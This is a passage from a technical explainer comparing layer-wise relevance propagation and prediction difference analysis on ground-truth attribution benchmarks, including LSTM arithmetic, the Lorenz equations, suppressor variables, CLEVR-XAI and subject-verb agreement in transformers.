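| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 8, 8, 8 |

In saturation, a negative joint effect cancels the inputs' independent effects. Each input of min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds 1 on its own, but together they also add only 1, so the joint effect is −1. Leave-one-out adds the full −1 to each input's independent effect, so both score 0. PDA does the same but averages over several baselines instead of using one.

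Because LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input on ReLU networks, the paper concludes that the rule counts only a first-order independent effect. "Independent" is misleading, because the gradient is the slope at the actual input, where the other features have their actual values. When three numbers are multiplied, none has an independent effect from a baseline of zero, yet gradient times input gives each a score of 24, the full product. In the two-input network, LRP-0 gives x₂ a score of 3, which is its independent effect of 2 plus the entire joint effect of 1.

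The alpha-beta rule distributes joint effects among the features involved, but it can also include other features' effects in a feature's score. Suppose the output being explained is h₂ alone, which is 3 because x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes −1. With α = 1, x₁ gets the entire 3 and x₂ gets 0, so the score for x₁ includes the reduction caused by x₂. The paper proves its result for this rule only from one layer to the next, so the proof doesn't establish which joint effects the input scores of a deep network contain.

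The evidence for the account is also stronger for PDA than for LRP. The researchers compared the scores predicted by their formulas with the actual scores for seven methods, including PDA but no LRP rules. For PDA, the average error was 0 on polynomial models and 2.69% on a small network with sigmoid activations. They placed the baseline close to the input, where this kind of approximation is most likely to be accurate. The theory applies to a smooth substitute for ReLU rather than ReLU itself, because the slope of ReLU is undefined at its kink.

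Finally, the paper proposes that a faithful method should account for nearly the whole output, give each effect only to the features involved, and count each effect exactly once. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet these requirements, but leave-one-out and PDA fail because they count joint effects repeatedly. This criticism is fair if their scores are read as shares of the output, but not if they are read as the results of separate experiments. The BERT experiments judged LRP against a standard that would itself be unfaithful by these requirements.

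### Finding the source of a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same assumptions. Even a single method can score the same prediction differently if its reference input changes. For the product x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference.

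LRP and PDA rarely share all their assumptions, so their disagreement alone says little about the model. But a few extra calculations can often narrow down the cause:

- **LRP gives a high score and PDA a score near 0.** Other features may be sufficient for the output, which we can test by removing several at once. If PDA used conditional sampling, the feature may be predictable from the others, and marginal sampling would then give a larger score. If LRP used the α = 1 rule, the relevance may have come through contributions that cancel, in which case LRP-0 may give a much lower score.
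- **LRP-0 gives 0 and PDA doesn't.** The feature's value may be 0, so that LRP-0 has to give it 0 whatever the network does with it. Otherwise the output may be flat near the current value and change further away, as it does for x₁ in the two-input network. Running the model on a few values in between would reveal this.
- **The scores have opposite signs.** The feature may add to the output, but less than it usually does, like the temperature of 36.5 degrees. Subtracting the feature's mean before training would remove this difference in a linear model. In a deeper network, the signs may still differ because of interactions, so it is worth running the model with the feature at its mean and comparing the outputs directly.

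## Tests where the right scores follow from a known formula

Extra calculations can show why LRP and PDA disagree about a prediction, but we need to know the right scores to tell which method is correct. One way to get them is to choose a formula and work out the scores it implies. We can then build or train a network that computes the formula and compare each method's scores with the right ones.

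### Problems with deletion tests

Researchers more often use deletion tests, which work on any model and don't require knowing the right scores, but it can be hard to say what these tests measure.

Deleting features produces inputs unlike those the network has seen. A sentence with three words missing may no longer be grammatical. Higgs, Jones and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) that pressure, wind and temperature constrain each other in weather data, so changing one alone can produce a physically impossible state. If the output changes, it may be because the network relied on the deleted feature or because the input was unlike those it had seen.

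Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion themselves. If a test removed only one word, leave-one-out would score best by definition, because it picks the word whose removal lowers the output most. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, took this into account when they removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film review sentences. Occlusion sets one word's vector to zero and records the change in the output, which is almost what the test does, so they set its score at 100 and the score for random removal at 0.

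| Method | Highest scores removed first | Lowest scores removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, change in logit | 96 | 50 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |

When the test removed the lowest-scoring words first, LRP did only half as well as occlusion. But occlusion also did only half as well when it used logits instead of probabilities. Since LRP explains the logit too, the gap is probably weak evidence of how well LRP divides the output.

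### What a formula settles

The four-feature rule from the 2008 PDA paper was a small test of this kind. PDA correctly gave the irrelevant feature A₄ a score of 0, but it also gave the other three features 0 when changing any one feature alone didn't affect the output.

The right score for A₄ is certain because A₄ never affects the output. The right scores for the other features are harder to determine, even with a simple formula. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one class score is sin(x₀) + x₁². The features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of x₁² is 1. If x₁ is 1, its score could be any of these:

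- Gradient times input gives 2, because the slope of x₁² is 2 at that point.
- Leave-one-out gives 1, because the term falls from 1 to 0 when x₁ is 0.
- PDA with marginal sampling gives 0, because the term is exactly as large as it is on average.

The benchmark uses gradient times input as the truth for this task. On its linear task, the true score is instead the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the PDA formula. The benchmark then takes absolute values and rescales them to sum to 1. A method's rank on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on whether the method's formula matches the one used to define the truth.

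A trained network also may not compute the formula exactly. In the linear task, the network was right 92.1% of the time, so it had learned something close to the formula but not necessarily the formula itself. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using small networks with weights set by hand. Each network isolates one type of behaviour, much as a programmer tests one function at a time.

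LRP and PDA would give different scores on several of these networks. In one, some features add the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If such a feature raises two logits from 3 and 1 to 8 and 6, LRP-0 starting from the first logit gives it 5 of the 8, unless it uses the correction that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed. PDA on the probability correctly gives it 0.

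Another network depends on a feature whose value is 0. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient with a heart rate of 0, which a model of heart disease should take into account. LRP-0 has to give this feature a score of 0, but PDA can compare the heart rate of 0 with other heart rates.

Lee and colleagues also include AND and OR networks, along with their expected scores. They don't list true scores for Boolean formulas in general, even though the formulas are known exactly.

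### Adding and subtracting with a recurrent network

Arras, Osman and colleagues chose a task where the right scores are less open to dispute. They trained networks to add or subtract two numbers placed in a sequence of irrelevant ones. If a network subtracts 0.6 from 0.9 to get 0.3, the natural scores are 0.9 for the first number, −0.6 for the second and 0 for everything else.

The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Gates control this memory by multiplying a signal by a number between 0 and 1. Each step of the sequence has two entries, one for relevant numbers and one for irrelevant numbers, so the network can distinguish them.

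For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with a single memory cell, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The networks were almost perfectly accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

LRP needs a rule for the gates. Arras and colleagues compared four:

- **LRP-all** gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.
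- **LRP-half** gives half to each.
- **LRP-prop** divides the relevance in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal.
- **LRP-abs** does the same with absolute values.

The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the first and second numbers, and what share of the total absolute score went to those two numbers. The right correlations are 1 and 1 for addition, and 1 and −1 for subtraction.

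| Method | Addition, correlations | Addition, share | Subtraction, correlations | Subtraction, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |
| LRP-half | 0.29, 0.51 | 54% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP-prop | 0.01, 0.10 | 18% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |
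| LRP-abs | 0.07, 0.12 | 18% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15% |

Spreading the scores evenly would give two steps out of 13 or 14 about 15% of the total, and LRP-prop and LRP-abs did no better than that on subtraction. The choice of gate rule therefore matters far more here than the choice between LRP and occlusion. AttnLRP uses LRP-half's equal split for products in transformers, where it works much better, so a rule's results in one architecture may not carry over to another.

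Addition is easier because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The network can add each relevant number to its memory as it arrives, and removing one leaves the other's contribution unchanged. Subtraction depends on their order, so the network uses its gates to keep track of which number came first.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails on subtraction because every training example contained two relevant numbers, so the networks respond unreliably when one is missing. This could explain the poor correlation for the second number. It doesn't explain why three quarters of the score went to irrelevant steps, since occluding one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. However, occluding an irrelevant step creates a step with two zeros, which never occurred in training and may have disturbed the gates.

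Even here, occlusion accurately measures how the network responds when part of the sequence is zero. The error is treating that response as the number's contribution to the original answer.

### When a gate carries the evidence

LRP-all's near-perfect scores come from a very favourable test, with a linear formula and a network of only 17 trainable parameters. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, report that LRP-all gets worse on the same task when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suspect that the gates then store some of the numbers, in which case LRP-all would miss them because it gives gates no relevance.

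Multiplying the two numbers would be a harder test, because the whole result is a joint effect. As with the product of three numbers earlier, the formula doesn't determine how to divide the result between them, so there would be no single right answer to compare the scores with.

A small game in the same work comes close to this. An agent collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM to predict the final reward, then used LRP to find the events responsible for it. LRP-all gave the moneybag no relevance because the network used it to open a gate. LRP-half and LRP-prop, which had done badly on arithmetic, both detected the moneybag.

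This example is only an illustration with a few sequences, and the modified network favours sending relevance through the gates. But the moneybag is clearly necessary for the reward, so a score of 0 would mislead anyone trying to find out what the agent should do. Occlusion would presumably have detected the moneybag's importance, since coins don't count without it, but Arras and colleagues didn't include occlusion in this experiment.

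### The Lorenz equations

Higgs and colleagues use a formula from physics instead of an invented task. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid. Its state consists of three numbers, which change over time as follows:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic, so in some regions a tiny change in the starting point soon leads to a very different state. Its plotted path looks like a butterfly's two wings. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data.

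The comparison covered seven methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, three versions of LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values. One version of LRP used the ε rule in every layer. The other two replaced it in the penultimate layer, one with the gamma rule and the other with the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.

From the equations, Higgs and colleagues calculated the true slopes, meaning how fast each predicted number changes with each starting number. They then built a separate reference for each family of methods:

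- For the plain gradient, the reference is the true slope.
- For gradient times input and LRP, it is the true slope times the current value.
- For integrated gradients and Shapley values, it combines the true slopes along a straight path from the average state to the current one.

Excluding the α = 1 version of LRP, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference. When Higgs and colleagues compared each attribution family's scores with the other family's reference, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. They conclude that the two families measure different things.

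Each reference score, which is treated as the truth, uses an existing method's formula but replaces the network's slopes with the true ones. Gradient times input can therefore differ from its reference score only if the network has learned the wrong slopes, so the comparison tests the network rather than the method.

For LRP, the reference also tests whether a rule behaves like gradient times input. The ε and gamma versions had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, while the α = 1 version had only 0.68, even though it used the α = 1 rule in just one layer. This confirms that the rule gives different scores, but doesn't show that they are worse. Higgs and colleagues have a better argument against using it for this purpose, which is that physical systems balance opposing forces and the α = 1 rule discards one side.

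The network's scores matched the references best in the unstable region between the wings, where its forecasts were worst. On the stable wings, its forecasts were better but its scores matched less well. Small errors don't grow much there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong slopes.

A function can closely match a line and still have the wrong slope. For example, a staircase with steps 0.01 high can stay within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere. At x = 1, gradient times input would give x a score of 0. Setting x to 0 and comparing the outputs would give a score of about 1, which is right for the line. Removal methods may therefore be less sensitive to wrong slopes, but only if the network is also accurate with the feature removed. That may not hold for the Lorenz system, where replacing one variable with its average usually produces a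 state that the system never visits.

Shapley values are the only removal method in the comparison. Higgs and colleagues try every combination of missing variables, replacing each missing variable with its average. With three variables, one third of the weight in each Shapley value goes to removing that variable while the other two stay in place, which is leave-one-out. The rest goes to cases where at least one other variable is also missing, so we can't infer from the result how PDA would have done.

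### Suppressor variables

A feature can be useful to a model even if it says nothing about the answer by itself. Suppose a sensor measures a signal z plus some noise η, and another sensor measures only the noise:

- x₁ = z + η
- x₂ = η

The model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove the noise from x₁.

Let z and η each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. If we knew only x₂, we would guess z correctly 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If we knew only x₁, we would be right 75% of the time, because x₁ is 0 in half of all cases and then gives no information about z. If we knew both, we would always be right.

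The table shows the scores for x₁ and x₂ when the signal is 1:

| Noise | x₁, x₂ | LRP-0 | PDA, marginal sampling | PDA, conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the second row, LRP-0 and marginal sampling give all the credit to x₂, the sensor that measures only noise. Conditional sampling always gives x₁ a score equal to the signal. It gives x₂ a nonzero score only when x₁ is ambiguous, because that score is how much x₂ improves on the estimate from x₁ alone.

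In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) consider such scores a mistake. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and x₂ is not. If a doctor took x₂ for a sign of disease, treating its cause would not help the patient.

They also show that even the best possible classifier gives x₂ a nonzero weight when the two features contain correlated noise. Deletion tests also count x₂ as important. In the example, setting its weight to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, while setting x₁'s weight to zero raises it to 2. A deletion test would therefore mark down a method that gave x₂ a score of 0, which is the correct score under Wilming and colleagues' definition.

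One method that meets the definition calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, this is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. However, the covariance describes the data as a whole and gives the same scores for every input, so it can't replace an explanation of a single prediction.

The other reading is that the scores are correct as explanations of the model and are wrong only when someone reads them as facts about the disease. The model computes x₁ − x₂, so raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. An explanation that gave x₂ no score would leave out half of what the model does, and it would not show that a fault in the second sensor would ruin the predictions.

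The difference matters in practice when a heatmap highlights something suspicious, such as a watermark. The network may be using the watermark as a shortcut to the diagnosis, or only to correct for a disturbance that affects nearby pixels. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attribution scores alone can't distinguish these cases. It would help to check whether the watermark is associated with the diagnosis in the training data, because a pure suppressor has no such association.

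Suppressors also occur in image benchmarks. *EXACT* (2024) describes 8 × 8 pixel images with a signal of two blobs on the left and a distracting pattern of two blobs at the top. The signal and the distracting pattern overlap in the top left corner, so a classifier can use the top right corner to subtract the distraction. In a harder version from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the signal appears only in the top left, which makes the top right even more useful. The precision of the methods that score suppressors dropped significantly. But the test counts only signal pixels as correct, so it penalises a method for reporting that the classifier used the top right corner.

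Many other benchmarks avoid the problem by keeping the background unrelated to the object. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) calls this unrealistic because lighting, for example, affects both. It examines whether whitening, which removes the correlations between features before training, makes explanations more accurate.

### The missing comparison between LRP and PDA

A search found no study that scores both LRP and PDA itself on the same ground-truth task. Existing tests tend to leave out one or the other. For instance, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the true scores by intervening on features, which would suit PDA, but it covers only methods that treat the model as a black box, so it excludes LRP.

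Occlusion is the closest substitute for PDA in the tests that include LRP. Both remove one feature at a time, so they have the same problems with saturation and joint effects. Unlike PDA, occlusion always inserts the same value, which matters when that value produces an unfamiliar input.

The subtraction task shows how much could depend on this. Every sequence contains exactly two relevant numbers, so if one is unknown, the rest of the sequence reveals that a relevant number is missing. Conditional sampling would therefore replace it with another number between 0.5 and 1, and the network would never see a sequence with only one. For 0.9 − 0.6, an accurate network would produce these scores:

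- The first number gets 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, since the average replacement is 0.75.
- The second gets −(0.6 − 0.75) = 0.15.
- Irrelevant numbers get 0, because their replacements are also irrelevant.

These scores add up to the output of 0.3 and would have correlations of 1 and −1 with the two numbers. PDA could thus pass the test that occlusion failed, even though its score for the second number is 0.15 rather than −0.6. Marginal sampling would probably not help much, because it would copy the same step from another sequence, and that step contains a relevant number only about one time in seven.

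LRP-all's advantage over occlusion on subtraction is therefore weak evidence that LRP is more accurate than PDA. Running PDA with conditional sampling on the same 50 networks would test this more directly, and it would take little compute because each network has only 17 parameters.

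## Tests where the right region or word is known

Few practical tasks have a formula for the right scores, but we can often say where the evidence should be. For example, a ball's colour is visible only on the ball, so if a network has to name that colour, a heatmap that highlights a nearby cube is probably wrong. Tests of this kind work on larger networks than the arithmetic tests do, but they check only where the scores fall, not whether their sizes are right.

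### Questions about rendered scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built such a test from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene shows 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The test has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones.

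A simple question concerns a single object, such as the material of a tiny cyan sphere. Because the scenes are computer-generated, Arras and colleagues could make a mask of exactly the pixels that belong to the sphere. They also made a looser mask that covers every object, to check that the scores at least avoid the empty background.

Complex questions involve comparing, counting or locating objects, so it is less clear which objects matter. For a question about things the same size as a small brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider mask adds the other small objects, and a still wider one adds every object selected at any step of the question.

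This is a better test than the test with the pasted dog because several questions share each picture, and the right region changes with the question. A method that outlined whatever stands out would therefore do badly.

The network was a Relation Network, which compares parts of a picture in pairs. Four convolutional layers reduce the picture to a 7 × 7 grid. The network combines every pair of grid positions with a summary of the question, processes all the pairs in the same way, adds up the results and chooses one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. The comparison of methods uses only the questions it answered correctly.

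### Two ways to measure a hit

Suppose a picture has ten pixels, three of which belong to the object. Those three score 5, 3 and 0. Two background pixels score 1.5 and 0.5, and the rest score 0.

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask. Here it is 8/10 = 0.8.
- Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains and gives the fraction that lie inside it. The top three pixels score 5, 3 and 1.5, so the result is 2/3, or 0.67.

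If the background score of 1.5 rose to 20, mass accuracy would drop to 0.28, but rank accuracy would stay at 0.67. A different weakness of rank accuracy is that it favours heatmaps that cover the whole object. A heatmap with its entire score on one pixel of the object would have a mass accuracy of 1 but a low rank accuracy, even if the network used only that pixel.

Both measures need one non-negative number per pixel, but LRP gives each pixel three scores, one per colour, and some may be negative. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best one for each method. For mass accuracy, the best way was usually to square the scores before adding them. Squaring makes large scores count for more, which would raise the 0.8 in the example to 0.93. It also removes the signs, so the test can't detect a method that treats evidence for an answer as evidence against it.

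### Results on CLEVR-XAI

The average target object in a simple question covers 428 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, so a heatmap with the same score everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. The table shows average results. Those for complex questions use the narrowest mask and exclude questions that involve counting.

| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Simple, large objects, mass | Complex, mass | Complex, rank |
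|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, pixel rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| LRP, α = 1 everywhere | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
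| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. That layer has only 7 × 7 positions here, so each covers a square about 18 pixels wide, while a small object is about 14 pixels across. This low resolution partly explains Grad-CAM's poor result.

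LRP with α = 1 came first in every column, but Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the same simple questions they used to score it. They acknowledged this, noting that users normally have no right answers to tune with. Integrated gradients needs a reference picture, and with a black one, a common choice, both its accuracies were only 0.27. LRP also varied greatly with the choice of rules. LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly, but using it only in the last three layers, with α = 1 below them, did about as well as α = 1 throughout or slightly worse. The top row therefore shows how well LRP can do with the right rules, which someone without masks might not choose.

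LRP kept its lead on the complex questions, which are a somewhat fairer comparison because the settings came from the simple ones. All three researchers work at Fraunhofer HHI, which co-developed LRP, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

### Does the network look only at the named object?

The test assumes that a network that answers correctly relies mainly on the object in question. When the network answers wrongly, it may have relied on a different object. In one case, it was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". The heatmaps highlighted a small brown cylinder, and every method had a mass accuracy of 0, even though the heatmaps probably showed correctly which object the network had used.

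Correct answers make such mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. To find "the large ball", a network might compare it with a smaller one, and a faithful heatmap would then give the smaller ball some of the score. A mass accuracy of 1 may therefore not be the right target. Mass accuracy depends on the network as well as the method. LRP's rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when Arras and colleagues kept only answers to which the network gave a probability above 99.999%.

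To check the assumption, they looked separately at questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the object. Mass accuracy was 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for integrated gradients, close to their results for all simple questions. This suggests that the network uses the object in much the same way for other questions, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the methods being tested. Covering the other objects and seeing whether the answer changed would be a more direct test. The masks also leave out shadows, which might help the network recognise shapes.

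The strong result for α = 1 can be consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding that this rule's heatmaps hardly depend on the class, because the two experiments changed different things. Sixt and colleagues kept the input fixed and changed the class being explained. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question changes the network's activations. LRP divides relevance in proportion to activations, so the heatmap can move to another object even if the choice of class has no effect.

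We could also test whether the heatmap depends on the class by keeping the question about a ball's material and explaining "rubber" instead of "metal". Both heatmaps should fall on the ball, though, so we couldn't use the masks to check whether the heatmaps differ as they should.

### Why PDA has no score

Arras and colleagues focused on methods that always give the same heatmap for the same network and input. They left out most methods that sample altered inputs, including PDA.

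The amount of computation would have been a problem anyway. A 128 × 128-pixel picture has 14,161 positions for a 10 × 10 patch, so ten samples per position take about 142,000 runs. All the simple questions would need more than five billion runs. A few hundred questions would need tens of millions, which is probably manageable for such a small network.

PDA's usual patch size would also put it at a disadvantage. Its scores spread up to nine pixels beyond the object, which is a lot when the object is only 14 pixels across. Smaller patches would reduce the blur, but removing a small patch from a ball leaves the rest of its colour visible, so the prediction might barely change. The other methods had their settings tuned, so a fair comparison would have to try several patch sizes for PDA.

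### Finding the subject of a verb

Grammar provides a similar test for language models. In "The dogs near the house are", the verb is plural because "dogs" is plural. The singular noun "house" is closer to the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would choose "is".

Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement in their 2025 comparison of explanation methods for transformers. They took sentences from Wikipedia in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. A grammar-analysis program identified the subject. They kept about 28,500 suitable sentences for each type of model. They gave GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 only the text before the verb, and gave BERT the whole sentence with the verb hidden.

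The scores explain the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. If "are" has a logit of 12 and "is" has 9, they explain the difference of 3. A word that makes any verb more likely raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels out and only the evidence for plural over singular remains.

The models chose the right verb form in 92% to 97% of cases. Always guessing "plural" would have been right only about 67% of the time, and following the nearest noun would usually have failed. This is good independent evidence that the models used the subject, or at least words that agree with it.

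In sentences like "These dogs near the house are", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural. If a model relied on "these", a correct explanation would score lower for highlighting it. PDA with conditional sampling could give "dogs" a score near 0 here, since every likely replacement would also be plural.

### How the transformer methods ranked

The comparison includes CP-LRP, AttnLRP, two gradient methods and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit splits the logit into contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, then traces only the attention contributions back to the input tokens. Like CP-LRP, it holds the attention weights fixed. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT.

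The table shows how often part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, as a percentage of correctly predicted sentences.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
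| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP did best on Llama by a wide margin. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit did best, and CP-LRP also beat AttnLRP. The plain gradient tied with AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model but was close to chance on Llama. On GPT-2 small, gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores.

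Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the ranking depends so much on the model, even though the architectures share most of their components. They suggest that BERT's results are lower overall because its inputs average 30 tokens instead of 11.

The special markers that some models add to the text may be a factor. In the Llama examples, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the marker that opens the text, and Achtibat and colleagues had seen CP-LRP do the same on an earlier Llama model. Such a marker can push the subject out of the top two places. BERT's inputs also contain markers. The lengths of the GPT-2 inputs suggest that they had none, and GPT-2 is where AttnLRP loses its lead. Ranking the tokens again without the markers would test whether they affect the results.

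Two further measures gave similar results. One is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a subject in third place counts as 1/3. The other is mass accuracy, calculated from positive scores without squaring. The highest mass accuracy was 0.41, for CP-LRP on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.15 for random scores. Even then, more than half of the positive relevance went to other words, though some of them may have helped the model find the subject.

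A fourth measure required a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. Most methods did worse than random on it. Arras and colleagues conclude that the requirement is wrong. This is plausible because a word can support the right verb form without being the verb's subject. But the same result could instead count against the methods, which shows how much such tests depend on judgement.

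Errors in the ground-truth labels also affect scores. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting these labels raised ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, a larger change than many of the differences between methods.

The 2025 comparison includes no removal method. Arras and colleagues cite the extra runs that such methods need, but leave-one-out would take only about a dozen runs for a typical GPT-2 or Llama input. They also mention that ALTI-Logit did better than erasure, which removes words, in earlier evaluations. That is weak evidence about how removal methods would do in this comparison, partly because of the labelling error.

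### Artificial birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests both relevance and removal methods on pictures of artificial birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Removing a part means rendering the bird again without it, so there is no gap to fill. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so such inputs are not new to the network.

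Hesse and colleagues treat the drop in the logit when a part is missing as that part's true importance, and check whether an explanation ranks the five parts in the same order. The test is leave-one-out with realistic removal, so, like other deletion tests, it favours removal methods. They acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model in which each part counts separately.

That assumption is doubtful here because the parts are often redundant. The 50 species are a random sample of 2,592 possible combinations, so we can calculate how often the other four parts still identify the bird when one is removed. They do for about 96% of species when the eyes are removed and 86% when the tail is removed. Either part may therefore seem unimportant when it alone is removed, even if the network uses both.

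Another of their tests handles redundancy better. It finds the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species, then scores the explanation against the set it matches best. The method therefore doesn't lose points when the network identifies a bird from its tail and wings alone.

The comparison covers 24 combinations of network and method. It includes two removal methods, RISE, which hides random regions and averages the results, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to such results. The only LRP method, by Chefer and colleagues, is designed for image transformers and combines relevance with gradients of the attention weights. It had the second-highest overall score, ahead of RISE and LIME on all three networks. However, Arras and colleagues note that this method does not conserve relevance within attention layers, so its success is weak evidence for how well CP-LRP or AttnLRP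 would perform.

All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may find important areas without reliably measuring their relative importance, or that a heatmap may be too simple to describe the network. The redundant parts could also explain the weak rankings.

### Shapes hidden in noise

In *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), the right region is a planted shape. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels and contains a T or an L made of four blocks, or both, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

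- The T and the L each have a fixed place, and the network has to tell which one is present.
- The same shapes change the background by multiplication instead of addition.
- The shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- Both shapes are present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

In the last task, neither shape alone indicates the class. The background is uncorrelated noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels beside the shape can act as suppressor variables. As in the earlier work by Wilming and colleagues, the benchmark counts any score these pixels receive as an error.

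Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on a linear model and two neural networks. Their main comparison includes LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. They measured mass accuracy and how far, on average, the scores would have to move to match the shape. The second measure is 1 minus that distance divided by the longest distance in the picture, about 89 pixels. High values on it are less impressive than they look, because a method whose scores are 9 pixels off on average still gets 0.90.

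No method was consistently best. The results varied widely between tasks and networks, and most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on unrelated noise. LIME often produced heatmaps that made no sense.

With smoothed noise, an edge filter beat nearly every method when the shape could move or when both shapes were present. The filter highlights sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the network, so it can't explain a prediction. It did well because the shapes stand out against a smooth background. A good score on this kind of test therefore doesn't prove that a method explains the network. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving shapes, which had to be very visible before the networks could learn the task.

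These results used mostly default settings, unlike the CLEVR-XAI results. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a fairer procedure for the same pictures and for brain scans with artificial lesions. The researchers chose each method's settings on one set of images and scored the method on another.

### Planted shortcuts

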